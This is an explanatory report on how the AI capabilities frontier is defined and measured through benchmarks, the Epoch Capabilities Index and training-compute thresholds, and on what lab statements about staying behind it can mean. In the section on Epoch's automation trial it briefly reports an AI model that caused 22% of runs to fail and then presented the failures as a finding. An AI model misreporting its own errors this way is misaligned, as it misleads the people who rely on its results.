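# The AI Capabilities Frontier: How Labs Define It and What Their Statements About Staying Near or Behind It Mean

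## What the capabilities frontier is and what a statement about it contains

The AI capabilities frontier is the best performance that any model in a stated set has reached at a given time, by a stated measure. A frontier model is one at or close to that level. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, counted seven in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

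The companies that build such models, usually called labs, often say where they stand relative to the frontier. Some have said they would not push it forward, some that they have to be at it, and some that the whole field should slow its advance. Whether a lab has kept to such a statement depends on what it meant by "frontier", which has had several meanings since it became an AI policy term in 2023.

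### The basic terms

A model is software that has learned to do tasks from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how models are usually trained. Data passes through layers of connected nodes, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. Those strengths are the model's weights, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

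Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A language model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text and learns from its errors. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller, curated datasets. According to *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper from October 2023, pretraining used the vast majority of the computing and was where models learned most of their core capabilities. Since January 2025, however, gains have come increasingly from work after pretraining and from extra computing power when models are used, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

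Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and people write the totals for large models as powers of ten, such as 10^26. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed.) By the UK government's figures, training compute grew by a factor of 55 million over the decade to 2023.

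A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Scores need to be interpreted with some care, because a current system can excel on a difficult benchmark and still fail at something basic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such abilities "jagged".

A lab can keep a model in-house, share it with chosen partners, sell access to everyone, or publish the weights. General release means making the model available to all customers. An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download, and the lab cannot recall the weights once it has published them.

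### How "frontier" became a policy term

An early definition of the frontier appears in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), which explains how developers could test models for very large-scale dangers. The paper "loosely" defines the frontier as models that are both "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and different from other models in scale, design or behaviour. It acknowledges in a footnote that calculating the average would require many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them.

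Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models differently, as highly capable general models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. They chose "could" over "do" because many of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They thought no broadly capable model at the time had capabilities that dangerous.

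Under this definition, regulators still need a way to identify models that might turn out to be dangerous. The paper suggested looking at models that advance the state of the art, or at those trained with more than some very large amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP, which it estimated would cost around $100 million or more. So even with a definition based on danger, regulators would find the models by their position relative to the state of the art or by their training compute. The paper also admitted that the definition was too imprecise for regulation as it stood.

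The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded in July 2023, needed a definition of "frontier model" to decide who could join. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founding announcement, limited the term to large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this covers only future models, because even the best existing model cannot exceed the capabilities that existing models already have.

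The British government avoided that oddity when it prepared the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), adopted by 28 countries and the European Union, uses nearly the same words and adds specialised systems "that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit also use the match-or-exceed wording, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026). That paper still finds no single agreed definition in late 2026, and it lists the view that "frontier AI" is hype among the term's current usages.

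### Relative and absolute definitions

These definitions are of two kinds, which Toner and Fist distinguished in *Regulating the AI Frontier* in October 2023, after a series of workshops with people from industry, universities and civil society. A relative definition covers models at or beyond the current cutting edge, so its threshold rises as models improve. An absolute definition covers any model above a set level of risk, however far the cutting edge has advanced. The Forum, the British government, and Shevlane and colleagues use relative definitions, while Anderljung and colleagues use an absolute one based on danger.

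A model that was the best in the world three years ago is probably no longer a frontier model under a relative definition, because better models have overtaken it. Under an absolute definition it still is, and so is every later model that is at least as risky, including cheap ones far behind the leaders. Toner and Fist thought the absolute definition fit poorly with the ordinary sense of "frontier", though they saw its appeal, since risk is the reason for regulating these models. They favored the relative definition as a more feasible basis for regulation because uncertainty is greatest about the most advanced models.

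A definition of the frontier is "absolute" if a rival's new model does not change the status of yours, but the boundary can still shift for other reasons. Anderljung and colleagues noted that a capability may stop being severely dangerous once society has better defences against it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute threshold, adds that the boundary also depends on the tools and permissions people give a model. Most laws use a compute threshold. The number stays fixed, but because algorithms improve, the same number of operations yields more capability each year. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

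A lab can leave a relative frontier by doing nothing, since others will move past it, but that won't take it out of an absolute one. A regulator may therefore still consider a lab to be building frontier models even if the lab has truthfully said it is behind the frontier.

### Four things a statement has to fix

Suppose a lab announces, "We will not advance the frontier." The quotation is invented, but it resembles Anthropic's early remarks about not pushing the frontier. To check the statement, a reader needs to know what measure the lab is using, which models it is comparing its own with, what distance it has in mind, and whether the statement is a description, an intention or a promise.

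Suppose a lab finishes a model that scores 154 on a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The best model on sale scores 150, and a rival has an unreleased model that scores 158. The lab uses its model in-house for five months, then releases it to the public. Did the lab advance the frontier?

#### The measure

If the frontier is the highest index score among models on sale, the lab broke its word, provided that 150 is still the highest existing score on release day. If the measure is training compute, it may not have, because it could have reached 154 with better methods and a smaller training run than the largest so far. If every benchmark counts separately, the lab could break its word with a much weaker model, such as one that scores 145 overall but ranks first on one coding test. Such a result is quite likely because models' abilities are uneven.

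Even a statement that names an index may not make clear which benchmarks the scores are based on. Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public index from the research group Epoch AI, using different benchmarks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes the company's warning that its scores are "not directly comparable" with the public ones.

Whether a gap appears to be growing or shrinking also depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier developers, whose compute keeps growing exponentially, with developers on a small fixed budget. The gap between them shrinks when measured by validation loss, which is roughly a model's error in predicting text it has not seen before. On some other measures, the leaders' advantage grows forever. The result depends on whether the measure has a ceiling. If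 it does, the small developers always catch up eventually. A lab that froze its budget in order to hold back could therefore appear to be catching up with the leaders or falling further behind, depending on how its models were measured.

#### The set of models

The public frontier in the example is 150, and the internal frontier, which also counts unreleased models, is 158. If the lab meant the public frontier, it breaks its promise on the day it releases its model, and the five months of in-house use do not matter. If the rival releases its model during those months, the lab keeps its promise, because 154 no longer beats the best public model. If the lab meant the internal frontier, it never broke its promise, although it had no way of knowing that. Had the rival's model not existed, the lab would have moved the internal frontier on the day it finished training, and nobody outside the lab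 would have known.

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind announced Gopher, which beat GPT-3 on a wide range of benchmarks, in December 2021. But Anderljung and colleagues point out that Gopher's documentation suggests DeepMind had developed it by December 2020. For about a year, an outsider comparing the two companies by their announced models would probably have wrongly put OpenAI ahead. Some models are now available outside the companies that made them but not to the public. Sexton describes Anthropic and OpenAI limiting their latest models to selected companies and organisations because the models are good at hacking, and whether such models belong to the public frontier depends on the definition.

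A lab might also be comparing its new models only with its own earlier ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses two tests of "frontier" for different calculations. One requires a model to beat every model released before it, and the other requires it to beat only its own company's earlier models. Under the second test, our lab's sentence would stop it from ever releasing an improvement, which the lab almost certainly didn't mean. But developers do use such baselines when they judge risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they variously compare new models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. It warns that when baselines shift, the absolute level of risk can gradually rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

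#### The distance

Read literally, "not advance" allows the lab to tie the record. It also allows the lab to release a model scoring just below each new record the day after it is set, indefinitely. Someone who took the sentence to mean that the lab would stay well behind, so as not to push the leaders to move faster, would feel cheated, but the wording allows it.

Toner and Fist distinguish a "thin" frontier, which covers only models with unprecedented capabilities or scale, from a "thicker" one that includes some models behind the leaders. Most working definitions today are thick. The Frontier Model Forum now counts a model as frontier if it outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", a definition meant to include more organisations able to contribute, according to its *Our mission* page. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,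 2026) includes systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". By that standard, a lab six months behind the leader is a frontier lab, and it can also say it is behind the frontier in the thin sense without contradicting itself. A claim to be "near" or "behind" the frontier needs a unit, such as months or points on an index.

The verb "advance" is also ambiguous. Shevlane and colleagues describe developers pushing the frontier outward through larger training runs and through more efficient designs and algorithms. A lab that published a better training method might help every developer get past 150 without releasing a model itself. Judged by its effects, that lab would have advanced the frontier, but someone looking only at the lab's own models would miss this.

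#### The kind of speech

A description, such as "our best model is not the leading one", is true or false on the day the lab makes it, and benchmark results can settle which. Because the invented sentence uses "will", its closest descriptive reading is a forecast. If the lab then releases the record-breaking 154 model, the release shows little more than that the forecast was wrong.

Read as a statement of intention, the sentence describes a plan, and it is false only if the lab had a different plan when it spoke. A lab that meant to hold back and changed its mind a year later has not lied, though people who relied on the plan may think it owed them notice. Checking whether the statement was true requires evidence of what the lab's leaders were thinking at the time, which outsiders seldom have.

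A promise is stricter, because the release breaks it no matter how sincere the lab was, unless the people it was made to have freed the lab from it. To tell whether the lab broke its promise, a reader needs to know who those people were and how long the promise was meant to last, and the invented sentence includes neither.

A version that outsiders could check might read: "Until the end of 2027, we promise our customers that we will not put on general release any model that scores above the best publicly available model on this index." The lab would break this promise if it put its 154 model on general release while the public record was still 150. Outsiders could verify this without knowing the lab's plans or what models its rivals had in-house. The lab could still train a model of any strength and use it internally for as long as it liked.

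## Benchmark scores as the measure of who leads

Labs usually cite benchmark scores when they claim to lead. The choice of tests, the way they are run and the rival models included can each change which model comes first, and among the leading models of late 2026 they often do.

### From test results to a claim to lead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 with graphs of its scores on nine benchmarks, one of them an internal OpenAI test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, called the graphs "somewhat selected", as they always are at launches, and noted that some showed only OpenAI models.

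Anthropic had released its own top model, Claude Fable 5.2, eight days earlier, with scores on a partly different set of tests. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding test FrontierSWE v2, ahead of the 65.5% of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model at the time. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, it scored 51.4%, second to the 53.9% of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. So the scores published with a model can include tests on which a rival did better. The comparison covered only models already released, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra the following week.

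The next choice is the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It determines what the model sees, which tools it has and how much of its earlier work it can keep. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, shows how much this can matter. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses two harnesses. The standard one gives every model a minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the provider adapter, uses features built by the model's developer that let the model keep its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

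ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. At other reasoning-effort settings, its score fell as low as 17.5% in the standard harness but never below 96.7% with the adapter. OpenAI had already drawn attention to the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes the same two features applied to an earlier model.

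ARC Prize now publishes both scores. If the frontier is the best performance any model has reached, the adapter score is the relevant one, because the model did solve the games. The standard score is probably better evidence of who leads, because every model is tested under the same conditions. However, it puts a lab at a disadvantage if the lab designed its model to rely on those features.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each task. Many benchmarks allow only one, a rule known as pass@1. Some count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, and others only if all of them do. A model with a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 60% under pass@1, 97% if one success in four attempts is enough, and 8% if all five attempts must succeed.

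OpenAI has published both scores that count a success on any of several attempts and scores that require success on every attempt. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a score of 99.2% for GPT-6 Astra "within four attempts" on a test of taking software apart. For GPT-6.2 Astra, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives 62.5% on a set of data-analysis questions, counting only those it answered correctly on all five attempts. A model with that lower score could still answer as many as 91% of the questions correctly on a single attempt.

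OpenAI also announced that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. As IBTimes UK explains, OpenAI ran its own model at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and compared it with Fable at its maximum. If anything, that should have helped Fable's score, but it also raised Fable's cost, and OpenAI advertised Astra as costing about 5% as much per task. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that had used a fallback model. If Fable averaged about 50% on the 113, including the other nine could have moved its score up or down by as much as 3.7 points. The missing tasks could therefore explain most of the gap, but probably not all of it.

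Sometimes there is no rival score to compare with. When OpenAI published its score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, Willison pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published result on the test. OpenAI's score was a record, but readers couldn't tell from it how far OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Few benchmarks have scores for every model, and 60% on an easy test shows less ability than 60% on a hard one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with both problems by estimating model ability and test difficulty together. Its statistical framework comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams.

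The central formula, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, predicts a model's score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, its ECI score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, a, sets how quickly scores rise as models get more capable. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by each slope gives 0.966 for ARC-AGI and 0.368 for WeirdML, which the formula turns into expected scores of 72% and 59%. A model with an ECI of 154 should score about 86% on ARC-AGI and 67% on WeirdML. So the same four-point difference in ECI raises the expected score almost twice as much on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

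The formula also works in reverse. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI implies that the model is ln(0.72/0.28) / 0.21 = 4.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty, so its ECI is about 150. In practice, Epoch doesn't know any of the three quantities in advance, so it estimates them all together from the full collection of results. Models tested on several of the same benchmarks put the results on a common scale, which lets Epoch compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

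The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's score is relative to those two. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, since scores near the ends of the range carry little information.

Individual results are noisy. Epoch starts by assuming that mid-range scores on a typical benchmark vary by about 10 percentage points around the expected value. That is equivalent to about 2 ECI points on a steep benchmark like ARC-AGI and about 5 on a shallow one like WeirdML, so one good result can't establish a lead of two ECI points. Combining many benchmarks reduces the noise, and Epoch gives each model a 90% interval to show how much remains.

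Scores can also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October, Fable 5.1 had risen to 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds results, so a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. A lab that promised not to exceed the best ECI score would need to say whether it meant the score on release day or after later revisions.

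### Averages, votes and task lengths

The other widely quoted index, from the company Artificial Analysis, uses simpler arithmetic. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of language models, lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0.

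In the ECI, the data determine how much each test counts. Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its index itself, so a change in the list of tests can directly change which model leads. In September 2026, the company revised its index twice in a week, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 lost a five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra as a result. Fable led by 66 to 61 in the first version. Four days later, Artificial Analysis added new tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, on which the top models no longer differed much, and the lead shrank to 57 against 55. Three days after that, it added two more tests, and both models scored 53. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* ("The leadership race in AI"), by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, follows the scores through all three versions. The revisions had a good purpose, since they also raised the share of hidden test material from 20% to 45%.

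Arena ratings use votes instead of an answer key. A visitor to an arena site gives two models the same request and picks the better response, and the site converts many such votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the standard Elo scale, the higher-rated model's expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in rating. In a web-development arena, GPT-6 Astra had 1797 and Fable 5.1 had 1762, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. With d = 35, voters would prefer Astra's work about 55% of the time, a lead that a customer might not notice. Improvado, a marketing-software company, reported that Fable 5.1 ranked first among agents on LMArena, with error bars that overlapped Astra's.

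METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, rates tasks by how long a human would need to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, though METR also publishes an 80% version. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, a two-point lead would mean a time horizon about a third longer.

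Researchers and commentators disagree about whether the time horizon carries over to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with automatic grading favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. This is a serious objection to using time horizons as forecasts, but the data don't show who leads because Anthropic has not released comparable figures.

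### The leaders in late 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are tied for first place on the ECI, but on other measures one of them is ahead, sometimes by a wide margin. In November, Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported the change and said the frontier had "changed hands again". Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* covers Fable 5.2's result in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC scores for both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

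| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | joint first | joint first | Mowshowitz |
| Artificial Analysis index | 62 | 65 at maximum effort, 62 one step lower | PYMNTS, Mowshowitz |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | 93.8% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 70.3% | 79% | Mowshowitz, Mowshowitz |
| ARC-AGI-3, score in the main results list | 100% | 97.7% | ARC Prize |
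| Agents' Last Exam | 5.5 points ahead | | IBTimes UK |
| Epoch's own work tasks | 65% | 82% | Hong |

Astra and Fable swap places on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness, so OpenAI and Anthropic could each truthfully claim to lead. Astra scored 100% with the provider adapter. The main results list doesn't label the setup behind Fable's 97.7%, but that score presumably also comes from an adapter, since it is so far above Fable's score with the standard harness.

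Fable's lead on the Artificial Analysis index depends on its effort setting. At "xhigh", which Mowshowitz considers the more reasonable setting, it ties with its rivals at 62. Higher effort costs more, and in most of OpenAI's launch graphs the Astra family reached a given score at a much lower price. Fable leads this index if the frontier means the best performance at any price, but Astra might lead if it means the best performance for a given budget.

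The largest discrepancy is between the ECI and Epoch's test of models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Epoch judged the output by the standards it applies to employees, and a model needed 100% for Epoch to hand over the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead, each averaging 65%. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. An ordinary benchmark might never test for such an error.

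A month later, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead. None of the six models in the new round met the employee standard. The first round had only 11 tasks, all from one small research organisation, so the gap doesn't establish a general ranking. But it is too large to ignore, and it fits Hong and colleagues' account of why benchmarks mislead, which is that designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and labs sometimes train models for the test. Two models can be equally good at such tasks and still differ greatly in the judgement that open-ended work requires.

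### Saturation, leaked questions and small margins

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer show which is better. In ARC Prize's results, ten entries from June to November 2026 scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series. They include Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, released five months apart. Fable 5.1, released between them, scored a point lower, but that difference is too small to show that Anthropic's models got worse and then recovered.

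The ECI formula shows why this happens. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, a model with an ECI of 166 should score 98.7% and a model with an ECI of 164 should score 98.0%. If the benchmark's difficulty were 165, the same two models should score about 55% and 45%. A lab that wants to show a clear lead therefore needs hard tests, and few tests stay hard for long. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that progress was outpacing the tests built to measure it, and that the gap between the top models was shrinking.

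The second problem is contamination. If a model has seen test questions or answers during training, its score partly measures memory. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the usual defence, in which the organisers report record scores only on task sets they keep hidden. OpenAI took another approach with GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have encountered those flaws in training, OpenAI also built a version using flaws from June to August 2026.

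Keeping a benchmark's questions hidden doesn't stop a lab from training a model on similar ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, in which case the ECI overrates their models. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the best closed models may be further ahead than the index suggests. Developers may also cherry-pick the scores they report. Epoch reduces that bias by running its own tests and collecting independent results, which it includes whether the scores are high or low.

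Epoch reviewed a batch of benchmarks in October, verifying one and judging three flawed. Mantell and Stewart add that four others came with too little information for a verdict.

Even on a sound test, many leads are smaller than the likely error. Journal du Net compared GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 on nine benchmarks, after excluding those the two labs had run under different conditions. Astra led on five and Fable on four. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, Astra scored 57.9% and Fable 55.8%. The version that Artificial Analysis runs has 66 tasks, so a margin of 2.1 points is between one and two tasks. If those 66 are a random sample of all such tasks, the standard error of a score near 57% is about 6 points. The error on the difference is likely to be smaller than for two unrelated samples, because both models attempt the same tasks, but two points would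 still be weak evidence of a lead.

Scores for a single model can differ by more than that. Journal du Net reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, while Hindustan Times reports 68.1%. Whether a rival that scored 66% would be ahead of Astra depends on which figure is used.

### Two models that each lead on one test

Better measurement would not remove every dispute, because models can be strong in different fields. Suppose model A is already on sale and scores 80 on a coding test and 60 on a maths test. Another lab then releases model B, which scores 70 on coding and 72 on maths. People could still disagree about whether model B has advanced the frontier.

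Suppose model A holds the record on an index of two tests, with 80 on coding and 60 on maths, and model B then scores 70 on coding and 72 on maths. With equal weights, B averages 71 to A's 70 and sets a new record. If coding counts for 60% of the index, A keeps the record with 72 to B's 70.8. The order flips when coding's weight passes about 55%, and there is no neutral way to choose that weight. If each test has its own frontier, B has raised the maths record from 60 to 72 and left the coding record at 80.

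A third model could also lead on average without holding the record on either test. If it scored 76 on coding and 69 on maths, its average with equal weights would be 72.5, the highest of the three.

A very similar real case occurred in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra had the top ECI score, 166 to Fable 5.1's 164. Epoch also calculates indices for particular fields on the same scale. Lee found that Astra set a record of 170 in maths but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167. If OpenAI had released Astra first, Anthropic could then have released Fable 5.1 and truthfully said that it had not raised the overall record, even though it would have raised the software record. Anthropic faced a similar argument in 2024, when it published scores for Claude 3 higher than GPT-4's.

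For someone worried about what AI makes possible, comparing models test by test is more useful than comparing their averages. Once B is on sale, anyone can use A for coding and B for maths, so they can get better maths results than before, whatever the two models' averages are. An overall index is especially weak for models built for one purpose. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

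## Training compute as the measure of a frontier model

Training compute doesn't depend on which tests anyone chooses, and a lab can estimate it before training from the planned model size, amount of data and number of chips. The lab can therefore tell whether a run will pass a given number of operations, whereas it can't measure benchmark scores until there is a model to test. This is a large part of compute's appeal to lawmakers. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and US rules have used 10^26.

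### Estimating a model's training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are mostly its weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token in training, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

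Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the EU's threshold. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only these active parameters. Training a model with one trillion active parameters on about 16.7 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^26 FLOP.

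The alternative is to start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the utilisation rate, which is the share of that peak the run achieved. *Thomson* (2026) is a technical report on a family of models whose developers had to show that the models were below the EU threshold. It describes one small stage in which 16 chips with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second ran for 10,674 seconds. At an assumed utilisation rate of 30%, that comes to 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. For the whole of their largest model, the developers used rates measured on a smaller one and got 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 2.2 times what a flat 30% would have given. Even people with full access to the records can therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of two, depending on the utilisation rate they use.

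### How well compute tracks capability

Benchmark accuracy rises predictably with training compute, and *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a simple law relating the two. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score developers can reach with a given pretraining budget after post-training. On four of six benchmarks, this ceiling stayed fairly stable over time. But models trained with similar compute still score very differently, so training compute is a better guide to the score a lab could reach than to the score its model actually gets.

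*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 14–18% of the differences in performance between models to the company that built them. For smaller models, the compute that two developers need to get the same performance can differ by a factor of as much as 61. At that extreme, one company could use 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model that another trained with 10^25 FLOP. The paper still concludes that the growth of compute outweighs everything else, but it leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

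Compute is therefore good at separating models that are far apart in scale and poor at ranking the leaders. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, against 3.6 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an updated version of Sonnet, as he told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

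GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, both released that summer, are an even clearer case. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Grok 4 a score of 147.4, although GPT-5's training compute is estimated at only about a tenth of Grok 4's. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. Transformer calculates that GPT-5's pretraining would have taken about 10^27 FLOP if it had kept to that pattern.

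### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because training runs keep growing. Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a fifth of the estimated compute used to train Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest known run in 2023, and about a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4, which was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

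There is also little agreement on what the compute threshold should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI, and four of the proposals would ban training above a set amount of compute. One sets the ban at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, a thousandfold range.

A relative threshold rises as the largest training runs grow. Epoch AI's *AI Models* database labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. Alternatively, a regulator could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. Under that rule, Grok 4 raised the threshold to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimated training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so a new model trained with that much compute would now only just qualify.

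Developers need to know what the threshold is before they start training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) suggests that a regulator could set it for a fixed period, such as three months, based on the largest model at the start of each period. The regulator would still have to know how large that model was.

### How many models each threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover up to 2028. They first projected the total compute available for all AI work, with median growth of about 4.1 times a year. This rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. They gave the lower estimate three times as much weight, a choice they describe as subjective. They then assigned 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

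They divided the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, about 90% of it typically went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, about 9% to those in the next factor of ten down, and so on. In their simulations, the largest model alone used 5% to 50% of the compute. They then drew models at random from each size band until they had used up the band's compute, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times.

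The table gives median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The counts for the fixed thresholds are cumulative, while those for the relative threshold include only models released that year.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
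| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year's end | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The medians imply that the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rises from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. A rising running total alone wouldn't show this growth, because the total would rise even if labs released the same number of large models every year.

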